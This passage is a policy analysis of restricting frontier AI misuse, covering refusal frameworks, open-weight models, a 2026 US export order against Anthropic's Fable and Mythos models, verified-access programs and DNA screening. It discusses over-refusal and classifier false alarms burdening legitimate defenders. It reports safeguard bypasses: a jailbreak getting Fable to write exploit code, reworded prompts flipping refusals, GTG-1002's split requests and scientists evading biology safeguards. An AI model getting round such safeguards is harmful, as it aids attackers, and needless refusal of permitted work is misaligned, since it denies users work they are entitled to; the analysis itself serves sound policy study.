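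Comparing the two versions of the model shows more directly what legitimate users lose. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic ran Fable with its normal safeguards on, so a weaker model completed some of the tasks. The safeguards probably account for most of the five-point gap. That loss is moderate for a programmer, but it would be much larger for someone whose whole job is security.

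### Judging a request by its content

Anthropic's September change moved the line from a topic (software vulnerabilities) to a kind of help (writing exploits). Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose a general method for drawing such lines. Most of them work at the AI security company Irregular. They object to banning whole topics, because that shuts out defenders, and to judging requests by the user's stated purpose, because attackers lie. In one of their examples, two prompts ask for exactly the same actions, including collecting password files and deleting the logs, and differ only in their opening words. Three leading models refused one and carried out the other.

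Linder and colleagues would instead rate the technical substance of each request on five dimensions:

- *Offensive action contribution* is the share of an attack that the model would carry out by complying.
- *Offensive risk* is the likely harm if the user means to attack, taking into account how far the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it.
- *Technical complexity* is the level of expertise in the answer.
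- *Defensive benefit* is how much the answer could improve a system's security.
- *Expected frequency for legitimate users* is how often defenders ask for such things in their normal work.

Contribution and complexity together indicate how much the model raises an attacker's chance of success. Multiplying that increase by the risk gives a rough estimate of the danger. Benefit and frequency indicate the value to defenders, and so does complexity, because an expert answer helps defenders who lack the expertise. The method estimates the danger of a single answer, because a few capable attackers do most of the damage, but adds up the benefit over all users.

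A series of requests about the same program illustrates the first dimension. Checking a company's private code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Searching the code for common security flaws contributes a little, and writing an exploit for each flaw contributes a lot. If the user also asks the model to find vulnerable targets and run the exploits against them, the model would carry out nearly the whole attack. All of these requests except the first are about security, so a topic ban would treat a routine search for flaws the same as an attack. Fable 5.1's new line falls between searching for flaws and writing exploits.

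The password request gets the same ratings regardless of how it begins. The experts judged that it would contribute meaningfully to an attack with moderate risk, offer little defensive benefit and rarely come up in legitimate work. The framework doesn't specify what a provider should do with these ratings, because that depends on how much risk the provider accepts. The ratings are expert judgments, not measurements, though Linder and colleagues report only minor disagreement among experts on how much a request contributes to an attack.

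The method would probably allow the first half of the payroll question, about where the system is weak, and restrict the second, about how to exploit it. This is better than refusing everything, but the thief, the consultant and the clerk still get the same answer. The frequency dimension counts against the consultant, since testers and incident investigators legitimately do things that most defenders never do. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings can miss a task split into small requests. They cite GTG-1002, an attack in which many minor requests added up to a serious capability, and say that a provider also needs controls that assess requests together.

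### Models that anyone can download

None of these safeguards affects someone who uses a different model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of the best open-weight models as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached their scores on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, level with Fable 5.1. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, level with the original Fable 5. By this measure, anyone can now download a model about as capable as the one for which Anthropic built its safeguards. The true gap may be larger, because laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

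Open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, found that the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Both studies found a gap of well under a year, but they used different tests and models, so their figures don't establish that it has grown again.

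Developers can't enforce classifiers on copies that other people run, and AISI notes that users can often easily undo refusal training as well. Some models may have few refusals to undo. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic, which published the study, competes with Z.ai, but the results are consistent with the other groups' findings on GLM-5.2.

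The safeguards on a closed model therefore protect only the abilities that open-weight models don't have yet. Supporters of output controls reply that even a temporary lead is worth having. AISI describes the gap as time to prepare, when people with access to the best closed models can repair systems before attackers get similar tools. Some evidence supports this. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that could build complete exploits by itself, only to selected defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable model became available to everyone, which happened within about five months.

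However, an access rule produced that head start. The argument from preparation time therefore supports output controls mainly when defenders are exempt from them.

Finding a flaw also doesn't protect users until they receive the fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with the web browser Firefox, whose maker, Mozilla, publishes some security fixes before shipping them. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from the published fixes and built working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. A defender who uses the months of lead time to find flaws may therefore put users at risk temporarily, unless the fixes ship as soon as they become public.

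How much a delay helps also depends on the field. AISI warns that its results apply only to cybersecurity. The same delay would probably help less in biology, because developing a vaccine usually takes years, while a software company can repair a browser in days or weeks.

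## Barring users by nationality: the US order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government withdrew the order 18 days later, after Anthropic had tightened Fable's output filter.

### From release to withdrawal

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement (HSF Kramer, *License to model*, 2026). Anthropic showed the government its new models before releasing them on June 9.

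Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government. According to Axios' *Scoop* on the order, an administration official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

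At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a license to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night and left its older models running.

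The Commerce Department first eased the order on June 26. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a second letter, in which Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a license. Anthropic said the partners were US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the public version, remained unavailable. Lutnick withdrew the whole order on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable the next day.

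### Why nationality was hard to check

US export rules define a foreign person as someone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A French engineer with a green card could therefore have kept using Fable, while a French colleague on a work visa could not. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign persons when they logged in.

Asking for identity documents wouldn't have been enough. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* notes that driver's licenses in most US states don't show citizenship. Anthropic had just announced identity checks for some users. HSF Kramer presumes this was to comply with the order, but PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* dates the new policy to June 8, four days before the letter. The policy covered only consumer accounts, and an Anthropic engineer said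 it had nothing to do with Fable or Mythos.

Business customers were a bigger problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such a rule may cover foreign staff who reach a model indirectly, through a company's internal tools or a product that sends requests to it automatically. Suppose a software firm sells a payroll product that uses Fable to an employer with a Canadian clerk. Anthropic sees only the software firm's account. The software firm sees the clerk's login, and only the employer is likely to have a record of the clerk's citizenship. To enforce the order, Anthropic would have needed all its business customers, and their customers, to check their own staff.

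Even a perfect nationality check would have selected the wrong people, admitting an American payroll thief and barring a Canadian security consultant. The order also cut off some of Anthropic's researchers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that a control on foreign staff might bar some of the people the company needed to fix the problem.

Anderljung and Hazell's Targetedness Ratio, which compares how often a control stops misuse with how often it stops legitimate use, illustrates the difference. In an invented example, 80% of attackers and 60% of honest users are foreign, so a nationality rule that blocks every foreign user has a ratio of about 1.3. If half of the foreign attackers get in through an American's account, the rule stops only 40% of attackers and the ratio drops to about 0.7, meaning it stops honest users at a higher rate than attackers. The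 identity check in the earlier payroll example had a ratio of 18. Anthropic actually shut out everyone, which gives a ratio of 1.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. It usually issues published rules, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public notice. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. BIS had never used one to bar all foreigners.

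Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The facts partly support the first ground. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give BIS reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide ban on that basis. Commerce could reply that "diversion" means an item reaching a hostile agency through someone else, and that a user in Canada could share an account with a user in China. That would be a reason to control foreign accounts in general, but it applies equally to accounts held by Americans.

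Both grounds depend on whether Anthropic exports anything when it lets someone use a model. The answer is clearest for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. Sending the weights abroad would be an ordinary export. Showing them to a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco would probably be a "deemed export", because the law treats a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on US soil as an export to that person's own country. An order limited to the weights would have affected some of Anthropic's staff but none of its ordinary customers.

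Customers send questions over the internet and get text back, but never receive the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a "release" of the model. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS also said that using software on someone else's servers is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

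Congress seems to have had the same understanding. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Critics of the order argue that BIS would not need the bill if it already had this power. The bill is some evidence for their view, but legislators also pass bills to settle doubts, and the Senate had not yet acted.

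Commerce's best reply is that access might let the technology out gradually through distillation, in which someone trains a model on enough of Fable's answers to give it some of the same abilities. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But Harvard Law Review points out that the regulations don't treat giving a foreign person in the United States object code, the translated version of a program that a computer runs, as a deemed export. This is so even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code that programmers wrote. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to Fable one. Distillation also takes a very large number of questions, so it is a better reason to limit heavy use than to ban someone from asking even one question.

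### Answers as controlled technology

Rozenshtein raises a theory that avoids the problem of release. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and controlled items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable explained how to build such software, the explanation might be controlled technology, and Anthropic would clearly have released it to whoever asked.

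The theory might cover an answer that gives instructions for building an advanced hacking tool. It almost certainly would not cover an answer explaining that anyone with an employee's password can redirect that employee's salary, because that information isn't needed to develop or use anything on the control list.

It also doesn't match what Lutnick wrote. He required a license for the two models by name, and he didn't identify a type of answer or the controlled items such answers would help people build. Most of the answers the order blocked didn't exist yet, and Harvard Law Review suggests the chance of getting one is again only potential access.

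If a court accepted the theory, an export rule would work much like an output control. A provider could comply by preventing the model from giving anyone the controlled answers, without learning users' nationalities. Rozenshtein concludes that a ban on all foreign access would then be justified only as a precaution, if Anthropic's filters didn't work well enough.

Commerce could have chosen a more orderly procedure. Mayer Brown mentions that BIS could use a temporary category on the control list to publish the technical features that concern it, so that every developer would know whether the controls applied to its models. On June 18, four House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation and notice procedure that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies, what evidence he had, and whether unrestricted models could do the same things (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter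 to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a congressional hearing in July that "is informed" letters don't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that license decisions do. He may be right about the letters, but that doesn't settle whether BIS can skip the notice procedure when it relies on its power over emerging technologies.

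### Legion's lawsuit

A court might have answered these questions. Legion LegalTech, a US company with staff in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would also seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). The company argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the export control statute. It also invoked a law that protects the free flow of "informational materials" across borders from certain economic sanctions, arguing that Fable and its answers qualify.

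That second argument is unlikely to succeed because Commerce relied on a different statute that has no such protection. The first is much stronger, for the reasons above.

Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and there is no public record of a ruling, a dismissal or a settlement in the case, so the legality of the order remains undecided. Courts usually decline to rule on an order that has been withdrawn, but Legion could argue for an exception because Commerce has kept the option of reimposing the license requirement.

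### How serious was the jailbreak?

Rozenshtein reports the government's version as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and issued the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks.

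Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood a minor finding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws. The vulnerabilities the company had seen in a demonstration were simple and already known. Anthropic later ran the tasks from the Amazon report on other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Every model it tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit code.

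These are a company's tests of its own product, but outside reporting supports them. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* says that the abilities described in the Amazon report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. The government has published no tests that contradict this. Kessler said the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and named CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, as the body that makes such assessments. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

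Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about how far the same technique could have gone with more work. CyberScoop says the report convinced officials that jailbreaks exposing Fable's more dangerous abilities were coming soon. That worry was reasonable because Fable shares its underlying abilities with Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model over one would stop nearly all new releases.

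Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out a lawyer's defense of the order, which is that a cautious government facing this uncertainty should stop a possible export first and settle the technical merits afterwards. This makes sense if the delay does little harm and the danger is specific to the model. But the delay left defenders without their best tool for two weeks or more, and more than 100 security researchers objected publicly. Attackers could still use Kimi K2.7, which a US order to Anthropic doesn't affect.

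The government's treatment of other companies also raised doubts about its motives. Rozenshtein wrote on June 15 that it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called the order selective action against a disfavored firm. The difference narrowed on June 26, when OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, though the government's letter to Anthropic had threatened criminal penalties.

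### A tighter filter for everyone

The partial return of June 26 had already relied less on nationality. Lutnick's second letter exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and its trusted partners, so a French engineer at an approved power company could use Mythos 5 even though an American at an unapproved one could not. The government was now selecting organizations, which are far fewer than users and can be held responsible for their staff. Anthropic had originally chosen its Mythos partners in a similar way.

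That approach could not restore public access to a product, and for Fable 5 Anthropic changed the filter. It worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behavior described in the Amazon report, and says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. The figure applies to one known technique and doesn't measure how the filter handles new ones.

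Anthropic also made commitments about its own conduct, which Lutnick cited in his June 30 letter (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The company would look for security risks and report them, coordinate with the government on releasing current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. It separately offered government testers earlier access to its models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

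Neither the classifier nor these promises required Anthropic to find out who was foreign. Lutnick justified the withdrawal by citing a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, but the public could use Fable on July 1 on much the same terms as on June 11. The differences were in what the model would answer and what Anthropic would tell the government. A rule about users had led to a stricter output control, largely because Anthropic could apply an output control to millions of people within weeks and CAISI could test it.

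The burden shifted from foreigners to all users. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. If the government was right, these false alarms came with closing a real gap, but if the technique exposed only routine defensive work, as the company said, the fix made Fable less useful to defenders and hardly any safer. In September, Anthropic began letting users of Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, which is most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. This suggests that at least the first half of their finding was never very dangerous.

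Commerce reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has tools to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the voluntary review in the June 2 executive order. HSF Kramer understandably questions how voluntary that review is. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He contrasted the episode with the permissive policy on selling advanced AI chips to China.

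Foreign customers have a more practical concern, which is losing access for reasons they can't control. A Canadian company that verifies every employee and uses the model only for defense can still be cut off overnight. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Andrew Bloster of the software security firm Black Duck says that security leaders around the world are now wary of depending on AI services that can disappear from the global market, and that Fable's return may not win back their trust.

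## Verified users: access programs for cybersecurity and biology

OpenAI and Anthropic give some customers a less restricted version of their models after checking who they are and what they do. A customer's identity and work are more relevant than nationality, since French and American security consultants do the same job. Both companies started with cybersecurity and also run smaller programs for biology.

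### OpenAI's program for security work

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched as a pilot in February 2026, now runs under the name Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers everyday defensive work such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red covers attacks on a system with its owner's permission and research into new vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply only for Blue, though OpenAI says a few may have Red access as an exception.

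An individual applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check that ties the account to a person. OpenAI conducts the check through the verification company Persona. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the process includes a government ID, a know-your-customer (KYC) check and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. Individual members also need a physical security key, a small device that stores a login credential nobody can copy, which keeps out a thief who has stolen a member's password. Biometric Update gave September 1, 2026, as the start of this requirement, while OpenAI's help pages gave existing users until October 1.

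Organizations instead go through a "Know Your Business" check and then an internal review, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. OpenAI considers what the applicant wants to do and whether the applicant can improve security for others. A purchase or contract doesn't guarantee approval.

Approved users still face refusals and limits on use. In late November, Blue users got fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but faced standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. Even Red users can run into blocks when a request looks offensive, abusive or too ambiguous. Users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers.

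### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic began with far fewer users than OpenAI. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that about 40 organizations were getting Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI was then expanding its program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to SecurityBrief. By June, about 200 groups had access to Mythos, including power, healthcare and communications organizations (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*). No newer count seems to be public for either company, though both have since opened their programs further.

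The two companies' approaches have become more alike. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program originally relaxed safeguards only on its less capable Opus and Sonnet models. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that the program would also cover Mythos. Since October 6, customers on paid plans have been able to apply for one of three tiers (*Cyber Verification Program*, 2026): Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access (*Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*).

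Approved users still face an output control, but it forbids much less than it does for other users. In July, Anthropic divided risky security work into two groups. Approval could unlock work with real defensive uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability to show that it is serious. An ordinary application could not unlock work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. An approval email from September, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), also lists "command-and-control" infrastructure, which attackers use to direct hacked machines, as still blocked. The approval covers only the uses described in the application, and Anthropic can narrow or revoke it if the customer does something else.

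For biology, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a separate Life Sciences Verification Program that gives vetted researchers access to the model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, compared with 74.6% for Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on. Most scientists would hardly notice a difference between the two models, but a virologist whose questions regularly trigger the safeguards would.

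OpenAI's biology program is harder to enter. As of July 2026, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program* was for select institutions that already had a service agreement with the company, and they had to request an application through their account representative. OpenAI considers an applicant's intended use and its biosafety and security controls. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the models still refuse to help with weaponization or other acute risks.

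### Giving defenders a head start

These programs are a form of differential access, a strategy of giving defenders more capable tools than attackers can get. A company can promote a low-risk tool to everyone, vet the users of a riskier one, and reserve the most dangerous for a handful of organizations. The strategy also involves choosing defenders whose work protects many others, such as those who fix flaws in widely used software libraries.

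OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses the term "defender's window" for the time before advanced hacking abilities become widely available. Open-weight models are only months behind, so an honest applicant loses part of that window with every week spent waiting for approval.

Defenders who most need help may also be the least able to qualify for it. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic is extending Mythos access to operators of critical infrastructure that meet strict security requirements. The requirements make sense because attackers who break into a careless operator could get the tool, but a small hospital with no security staff is unlikely to meet them. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidized access, training and technical support for organizations that protect essential services. A small hospital probably needs the training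 more than cheap access, since its staff have to understand a vulnerability report before they can act on it. A well-secured organization could also run the model and test the hospital's systems for it.

### Matching the check to the question

The companies mostly approve a user for a broad field of work. Wybitul proposes that experts sort sensitive knowledge into narrower categories and attach a check to each. In his example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

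Experts would have to break a dangerous project down into the pieces of knowledge it requires. For a dangerous pathogen, these include how to obtain, grow and purify it, and how to operate the equipment. The experts would then estimate how often each piece is used for harmless work and how often for harmful work. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent, since it lists the ingredients of some weapons as well as the weapons themselves. But some knowledge may be indispensable to both a weapon and a vaccine, and in that case dividing it into smaller pieces won't separate the harmful use from the harmless one.

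The system releases an answer to anyone with the right credential. For everyone else, it refuses if the answer clearly belongs to a restricted category, and shows the user which verification would unlock it. In a borderline case, it can let the model write the answer but log the exchange in more detail and review the text for safety before the user sees it. This reduces the damage from classifier errors but doesn't eliminate it, because the system checks credentials only when the classifier flags an answer as sensitive.

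Wybitul distinguishes two uses of user verification. If a provider asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users lose nothing, since they can still accept the refusal. Safety need not suffer either, provided the check deters nearly all attackers. A provider could also require verification for questions it now answers freely. This would make it harder for an attacker to assemble a forbidden answer from harmless-looking pieces, but it would burden honest users.

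To estimate this burden, Wybitul considers a deliberately crude system that requires verification for every question about pathogens. Using data from the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, he estimates that it would affect 0.85% of all requests. A better-targeted system would affect fewer. The estimate didn't come from a trial, so it doesn't show how many people would complete the check, give up or switch to another model.

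This average, too, does not show how unevenly the burden falls, because many of the affected requests would come from the same biologists. The burden is small for a biologist who can verify once and carry on, but one whose country issues no suitable certificate would lose access to a large part of her field.

### Know Your Scientist

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, make a stronger case for checking users in biology. They focus mainly on specialized AI tools that design proteins or predict their structures. Filters work poorly for these tools because nobody can reliably predict from a new protein's sequence whether it will be harmful. Software can compare a design with known pathogens and toxins, but a new sequence may have the same dangerous function as one of them without closely matching any. Databases of protein functions are incomplete, and users can get around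 keyword filters by rewording their requests.

Their alternative borrows from the rules against money laundering, under which banks combine KYC checks with a watch for unusual transactions. It has three tiers:

- *Institutional gatekeeping.* Researchers apply through their university, company or hospital, which confirms their identity and role and vouches for the planned work. The host of the tool decides which institutions to trust. For a small protein model it might accept most research institutions, while for a model that can design whole genomes it might require a record of strong oversight.
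- *Output screening.* Software compares each design with known pathogens and hazardous functions. A match prompts questions and doesn't automatically lead to a refusal.
- *Behavioral monitoring.* The host looks for patterns over time that don't fit the declared research. A person must review the case before the host suspends anyone.

Their criticism of screening applies less to the second tier, where a match only has to give a reviewer a reason to look. In one of their examples, a researcher working on influenza vaccines generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. The software flags them, and the reviewer sees that they fit the declared project. If the same sequences came from someone who claims to study mitochondrial genomes, the reviewer would investigate more closely.

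Institutions have a reason to vet users carefully, because a host can cut off a whole university that keeps vouching for people who misuse the host's tool. Feldman and colleagues also propose that hosts share lists of banned users, so that those users could not move to a competitor. Hosts could do all this without new legislation. However, a host that joins voluntarily may lose customers to one that does not vet users, and hosts cannot monitor people who run a downloadable tool on their own computers.

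An employer can confirm that someone is a scientist much more easily than it can predict what that scientist will do. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) mentions a case Anthropic reported in September, in which working scientists got around the company's biology safeguards and regional restrictions. Anthropic did not claim that they meant any harm. Some might have passed an institutional check, so the first tier needs the monitoring in the third. The case also suggests that poorly targeted restrictions can push legitimate researchers to evade safeguards as attackers do.

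The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, has a similar plan called managed access. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter proposes stricter checks on users for riskier tools and treats fair access as a goal alongside security. Carter recommends that platforms apply transparent and consistent criteria, and that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow the procedures. A month after the framework appeared, Yassif wrote that NTI would next define a clear set of risk tiers and work on a platform to demonstrate the idea.

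Yassif also wants to control access to some of the data needed to train future biological models. Checking a model's users would achieve little if attackers could train an equivalent model on open data. Removing published data from the internet would probably be futile, but laboratories have yet to generate most of the data that more powerful models will need.

### Why security researchers are harder to vouch for

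Both *Know Your Scientist* and Wybitul's strictest checks rely on trust anchors, which are organizations or certificates that a provider can use to judge a stranger. Biology has more such anchors than cybersecurity does.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can vouch for a user** | A research institution, often with a biosafety committee | An employer or client, if there is one |
| **Official approval** | Required for work with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins | Not generally required for testing software |
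| **What an attacker needs besides advice** | Materials, equipment and laboratory skill | Often just a computer and an internet connection |
| **Later checkpoint** | Suppliers of DNA and equipment | Mostly the target's own defenses |

Feldman and colleagues point out that most biological designs are useless until someone tests them in a laboratory, which usually requires an institution. Asking that institution to approve access to an AI tool adds one more step to a process that already includes safety and ethics reviews.

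Security research has no such bottleneck. An independent researcher can find a serious flaw in a web browser from home, and many good researchers have no professional certificates. A security test is legitimate if the system's owner has permitted it. That permission applies to one system for a limited time, so no general credential can establish it. When the security consultant in the payroll case asks how to exploit the system, OpenAI can verify her identity and her firm, but only her contract with the employer shows that the test is authorized. A provider could ask to see the contract, but it would need staff to read thousands of them and some way to detect forgeries.

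Institutional oversight in biology is also a weaker basis for verifying users than it looks. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States has no single law on biosafety and biosecurity. Outside the federal program for certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, oversight relies on a mix of other laws, guidance and self-governance. A biosafety committee's approval is therefore good evidence that a laboratory follows a process, but its quality will vary by institution.

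### When advice becomes DNA

An attacker with a virus design still needs the genetic material, so screening orders for synthetic DNA applies no matter where the customer got the design, including from an open-weight model.

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and submit every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, to a screener that the standards agency NIST has tested. They must also report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

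The policy also covers new benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. These machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

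These requirements are much easier to check than the previous ones. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the old framework relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied, while the new one relies on NIST's tests and a public list of approved suppliers. The Congressional Research Service says the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the AI tools' developers.

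The policy's largest gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers with both publicly and privately funded customers may choose to screen everyone, but a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarizes reporting by *Science* on other weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that an attacker could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that older benchtop machines remain in use and that scientists can modify DNA without ordering any. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money for its new work. But Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, and Esvelt said the policy would make misuse harder. Joining hundreds of short pieces takes skill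 and time, so the 50-nucleotide threshold still stops some people.

The best way to test screening is to place disguised orders for dangerous sequences and count how many suppliers ship them. In a test published in 2024, Esvelt's group at MIT ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus this way, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. The test predates the new policy, under which NIST tests suppliers as well as screeners. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a target that 90% of suppliers should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030. The authors' organization, Sentinel Bio, also wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers. If suppliers only just met both targets, an attacker could still find some willing or careless ones, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep attackers from learning which suppliers those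 are.

The Congressional Research Service cites NIST's view that current screening tools could miss new dangerous sequences designed by AI. The same problem makes filters unreliable for protein design tools, so customer checks matter at the DNA supplier too.

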